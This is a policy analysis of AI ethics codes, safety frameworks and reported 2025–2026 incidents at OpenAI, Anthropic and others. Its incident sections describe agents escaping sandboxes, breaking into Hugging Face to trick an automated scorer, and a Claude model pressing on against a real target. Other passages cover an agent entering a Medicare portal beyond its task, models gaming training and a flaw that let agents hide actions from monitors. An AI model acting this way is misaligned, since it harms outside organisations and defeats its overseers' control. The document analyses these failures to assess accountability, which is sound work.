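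The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions, among either students or professionals. Excluding the two students who appeared not to have read the code properly did not change this result. In the scenario based on Volkswagen, the response counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code would have built the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

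This result doesn't prove that the code has no effect. With groups of 49 and 56, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points on a question that divides people evenly. Correcting for 11 tests, as McNamara and colleagues did, lowers that chance. The experiment could easily have missed a ten-point effect, which would matter in a large profession. The comparison group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment tested what the code adds to that message. Earlier studies in other fields had mixed results, and several found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code.

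An incidental finding that may be more useful is that none of the nineteen students who recognised the Volkswagen case said they would build the software, while the other students were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that connecting a decision to a well-known scandal might influence developers more than a code of ethics does. But they did not randomise which students knew about the case, and students who follow such news may be more cautious anyway.

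The experiment is indirect evidence against relying on AI ethics principles alone, because it did not involve AI and measured what people said they would do. Baldwin and colleagues review interview and survey research that supports the same conclusion, including Vakkuri and colleagues' finding that AI ethics guidelines had little effect on developers' practice. But the experiment's result doesn't apply to technical controls such as the approval gate described earlier, which holds an expensive order whether or not the developer has read a code of ethics.

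### Whether people lack knowledge or authority

Survey respondents and interviewees differed on the main obstacle. In the second McKinsey survey, 59% of respondents cited gaps in knowledge and training, up from 51%, followed by budget constraints at 48% and regulatory uncertainty at 41%. Only 14% cited a lack of executive support. Many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed named a lack of leadership support as their main problem.

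Companies may have changed in the years between. The difference also depends on who answered. People who decide how much to invest in AI are unlikely to name executives as the obstacle, and ethics workers whose advice is ignored may blame leaders for a problem that nobody knows how to solve.

Both explanations have support. Baldwin and colleagues report that several earlier studies, including one by Morley and colleagues, found practitioners most familiar with data protection and less sure about fairness or explainability. Training could help if it teaches engineers how to measure a model's error rates and which results should stop a release. The ACM experiment suggests that just showing them the principles would not be enough. But auditors can know what they want changed and still lack the power to insist on it. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors had made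 recommendations that nobody implemented.

A large company could compare the two remedies in an experiment by randomly assigning product teams to two groups. One group would receive specialised training, and the ethics reviewers of the other would get authority to delay a launch. The company could then count how many of the reviewers' recommendations the teams in each group had built into their products by release.

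## Incidents and release decisions in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped training runs and held back tests or releases, in several cases after their models had broken into other organisations' computers. The companies' incident reports describe which controls were running at the time, something scorecards can rarely establish. But outsiders have been able to check only part of the reports.

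### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's main relevant commitment was its Preparedness Framework, under which it had classed its model GPT-5.6 Sol as "High" for cybersecurity, the lower of the framework's two danger levels. According to *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), a High rating requires tighter security, as well as safeguards against a model that deceives its developers or works against them during large-scale internal use.

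When OpenAI measures how well a model can attack software, it turns off some of the safeguards in customers' versions because they would hide what the model can do. In these tests, OpenAI relied mainly on a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep each agent away from the internet and other agents.

The sandbox had been failing since May. Agents left notes for one another in a shared internal service, and by the end of the month some were using it to reach the internet. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that one team noticed both problems at the time. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert found a test in which agents were passing notes this way, but on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, OpenAI took the service offline after finding that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. It resumed cyber tests two days later,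 and by 8 July agents were reaching the internet again.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it.

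Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were affected. On 19 July, an alert about suspicious activity on its network led OpenAI to investigate, and it connected the two events a day later. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

OpenAI already used programs to check models' chains of thought for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most internal coding agents, but not in these tests. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors. An alert also helps only if staff act on it, and they had let the test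 continue after the June alert.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring for all tests and reinforcement learning (training by reward) in which a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. Staff who can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false are expected to pause the activity. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers, so a control can be expensive to run everywhere even after a company has built it.

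It is less clear that OpenAI broke a promise. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode told Nolan that the internal model appeared to meet the framework's higher level, "Critical", at which OpenAI had promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, agreed on a plain reading, but noted that the threshold requires attacks "of all severity levels" and that these might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer the question directly. In September it said a different model, Astra, was the first it was designating as Critical, which implies that it had not given the model behind the attack that designation.

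The break-in is therefore much stronger evidence of an adequacy gap than of an implementation gap. The tests needed better containment and monitoring than they had, whether or not the framework included a commitment to provide them.

The independent investigation can't settle the matter either. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, concentrated on 7–13 July, and did not cover the earlier incidents during training or the company's planned remedies. OpenAI could redact non-public information, though the investigators say that, apart from the redactions they noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. The public account of the missed warnings in May comes only from OpenAI.

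A California official told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB-53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. LawAI, a legal research group, considers it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered any existing reporting law.

### Anthropic's tests on the open internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to find its own incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) cites no published promise about how the company isolates its tests. The control was a closed environment run by a contractor, Irregular, and the prompt told the model that it had no internet access. The model did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

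In six test runs, Claude models entered the systems of three real organisations while looking for a fictional target. In the most serious case, Opus 4.7 obtained credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. It continued after recognising that the target was real. Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, after wrongly concluding that it was still in a simulation. An internal research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real.

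The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July, had identified all three incidents by the next day, and contacted the organisations on 27 July. The two it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Anthropic had not detected them before the review either, so they might have stayed unknown if OpenAI had not disclosed its own.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, meaning the model's tendency to behave as intended. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) called them a failure of operational security as well as two alignment problems. The models had explained away evidence that the internet was real, and they had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release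 audits "did not warn us" of misalignment this severe. The misconfiguration let the models reach real systems, but it doesn't explain why one of them continued after recognising where it was.

Anthropic has since built a program that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. It also asked outside testers to check before each test that the environment is sealed and that the task is possible.

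Anthropic had also been monitoring its internal coding agents, but it says this work "missed" evaluations, especially those run by third parties. The two companies therefore had the same weakness. Both had promised to test for dangerous capabilities, and their frameworks depend on those tests, but an accurate test may require turning safeguards off, which makes poor containment especially dangerous. Meta disclosed a similar breakout within days of OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

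### The Medicare portal and the late email

In a third case, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent collecting public health data for an ordinary research task gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent opened non-public files and wrote a small test file on the server. OpenAI says its review found no access to patient records.

The agent's task required only public data, but its controls did not restrict it to public files. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August while reviewing its models' past activity. Apparently, no clear commitment covered what the company should do next. Companies can still decide whether to disclose such incidents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, a Czech report on the case.

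OpenAI told the Australian government about the intrusion on 10 September, twelve weeks after it happened, by emailing a general inbox that staff checked once a day. Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Guardian Australia, notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had met Australia's deputy prime minister nine days earlier, but the breach did not come up. The government took several more days to pass the email to its cybersecurity centre, so OpenAI was not responsible for the whole delay.

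Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, admitted to a parliamentary committee that the company should have informed those affected much earlier. He also described new internal measures for dealing with rogue agents, as White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

The intrusion did little damage as far as is known, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described it as minor. But the delay left the portal's operators unaware of a weakness that someone else could have exploited. Because there was no clear promise to notify victims, this failure is part of the adequacy gap.

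In November, the Australian government responded by accepting all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. It plans to create a regulator that can fine developers and test models independently, and to make it mandatory to report incidents by a deadline. It will also consider criminal penalties for failing to prevent serious harm by a model. The agent had broken no existing law, and the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. OpenAI is therefore unlikely to face consequences for this case.

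### A late model card and a disputed safeguard

Some alleged breaches involve no known harm. Google had promised in the White House pledges to publish reports on its significant new models. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 without a model card describing its tests and limitations. After critics pointed this out, Google said the release was experimental, and it published a card in April.

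People could use the model for about three weeks before they could read that account of its safety. The delay doesn't show that Google had skipped any tests or safeguards. The pledge was voluntary and set no deadline, so a regulator had nothing to enforce.

The February 2026 allegation against OpenAI was more serious because it concerned a control. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, and that the company had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI might also have violated SB-53.

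OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It said the safeguards were necessary only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated such autonomy. But it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI had explained its interpretation in the safety report it published with the model, so the public learned of it only when the model was released.

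Nolan, who revisited the dispute in July, mentions no ruling by a regulator. By then the argument about autonomy was harder to make, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked for days. OpenAI could still argue that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", but those tests involved tens of thousands of agents. If a definition of deployment excludes such tests, the safeguard doesn't cover one of the places where it is most needed.

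### What the Critical rating changed for Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra is the clearest example of a written threshold affecting a company's actions. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security requirements. On 1 September, it confirmed the Critical rating.

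When OpenAI released Astra, it limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. For other customers, the model's safeguards could interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that when this happened to a program using Astra through OpenAI's programming interface, the task would stop. These limits are better evidence of a binding commitment than a new policy document would be, because they made OpenAI's own product less useful to customers.

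OpenAI still did not stop all development, and continued smaller-scale work on Astra under the new controls. The promise allowed this because it required a halt only until OpenAI had "specified" standards for a Critical model. The company wrote the standards, decided when it had met them and judged the remaining risk acceptable for release.

OpenAI tested whether Astra would repeat the behaviour seen in July. According to OpenAI, in simulations built from the hardest tasks in the same test, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had a stake in the result because it was preparing to release Astra, and it already knew these tasks were a problem.

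### Commitments and incidents as causes

Astra's restrictions came less than three weeks after OpenAI had connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack. To see whether the framework or the attack was responsible, it helps to compare them with other decisions in 2026:

| Decision | Reason reported | Kind of trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic undoes three days of training (February) | Signs that the model was gaming its training | Problem in training |
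| Anthropic freezes changes to its training environments for about a month (April) | Flawed environments appearing faster than it could fix them | Problem in training |
| Anthropic stops cyber evaluations (23 July) | Evidence that Claude may have reached the internet | Incident |
| OpenAI stops all work with the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack (25 July) | The attack | Incident |
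| OpenAI pauses Astra work that lacks the new security controls (7 August) | Astra might be Critical | Written threshold |
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (announced 18 August) | The attack and Astra's capabilities | Both |
| OpenAI limits Astra's cyber functions (1 September) | Astra is Critical | Written threshold |
| OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models for 11 days (September) | A model gained limited internet access | Incident |
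| OpenAI shelves the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Internal test |

Only two of the nine decisions rest on a capability threshold alone, and both concern Astra. The decision in the last row is the hardest to classify. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026), relaying the Wall Street Journal, attributes it to the model's behaviour in testing. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* notes that the decision came within days of the news about the Australian breach, so public pressure may also have contributed.

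The same framework had much less effect in February, when there had been no recent break-in. OpenAI read an ambiguous requirement narrowly and released GPT-5.3-Codex. In August, after the attack, it paused training and said it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". This suggests that the incident made OpenAI more cautious, but the difference may also be partly because the framework is stricter about Critical models than about High ones.

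In June 2025, as its models approached the High level for biology, OpenAI described plans for stronger safeguards and more outside testing. No incident prompted these plans, so a threshold can lead to preparations by itself. The most likely explanation for the events of 2026 is that the framework determined which model OpenAI restricted and in what ways, while the attack made the company willing to pause training more widely.

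Anthropic's April freeze and summer pauses came after it had replaced its firm pause commitment with a conditional one, so they also weaken the idea that a company pauses only when it has promised to. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the training environments in use for defects and reinstated them only once they were fixed. In the summer, it also paused higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. But these stops were short, and they don't show that Anthropic would accept a long one while a competitor moved ahead.

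When restraint follows an incident, somebody has already been harmed. The response may also focus too narrowly on the last failure. In September, after OpenAI's August security work, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet. OpenAI then had agents try to break out of its restricted environments. Some escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. It says the agents found no easy way to escape while hiding their activity from its monitors.

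On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, the outside organisations behind the Hugging Face investigation, described other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

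### Why these cases can't be counted as a trend

A single well-documented case can prove that a control was missing and show how that caused harm, but it can't show how often this happens. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern".

Anthropic is unusual in having published the number of runs it reviewed. It counted six incidents in 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, but even a low rate can mean many incidents when a developer carries out many runs. The count also includes only runs in which Claude entered a real organisation's systems, so it leaves out flawed test environments that happened to do no damage. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, but without the number of runs it reviewed,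 readers cannot calculate a rate to compare with Anthropic's.

The timing of the disclosures also does not by itself show a sudden deterioration. Most of these intrusions became public between July and September 2026, but Anthropic's first incident happened in April and the Medicare intrusion in June. The companies found them only when they reviewed old records after the Hugging Face attack. A company that has reported no intrusions may have better controls or may not have checked its records.

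Testing has also expanded. Anthropic began its cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 with 40 challenges and has added more benchmarks since. More tests mean more chances for an agent to escape, even if each test is as well contained as before. To find a trend, the companies would have to search earlier years' runs just as thoroughly and publish the number of incidents and runs for each year.
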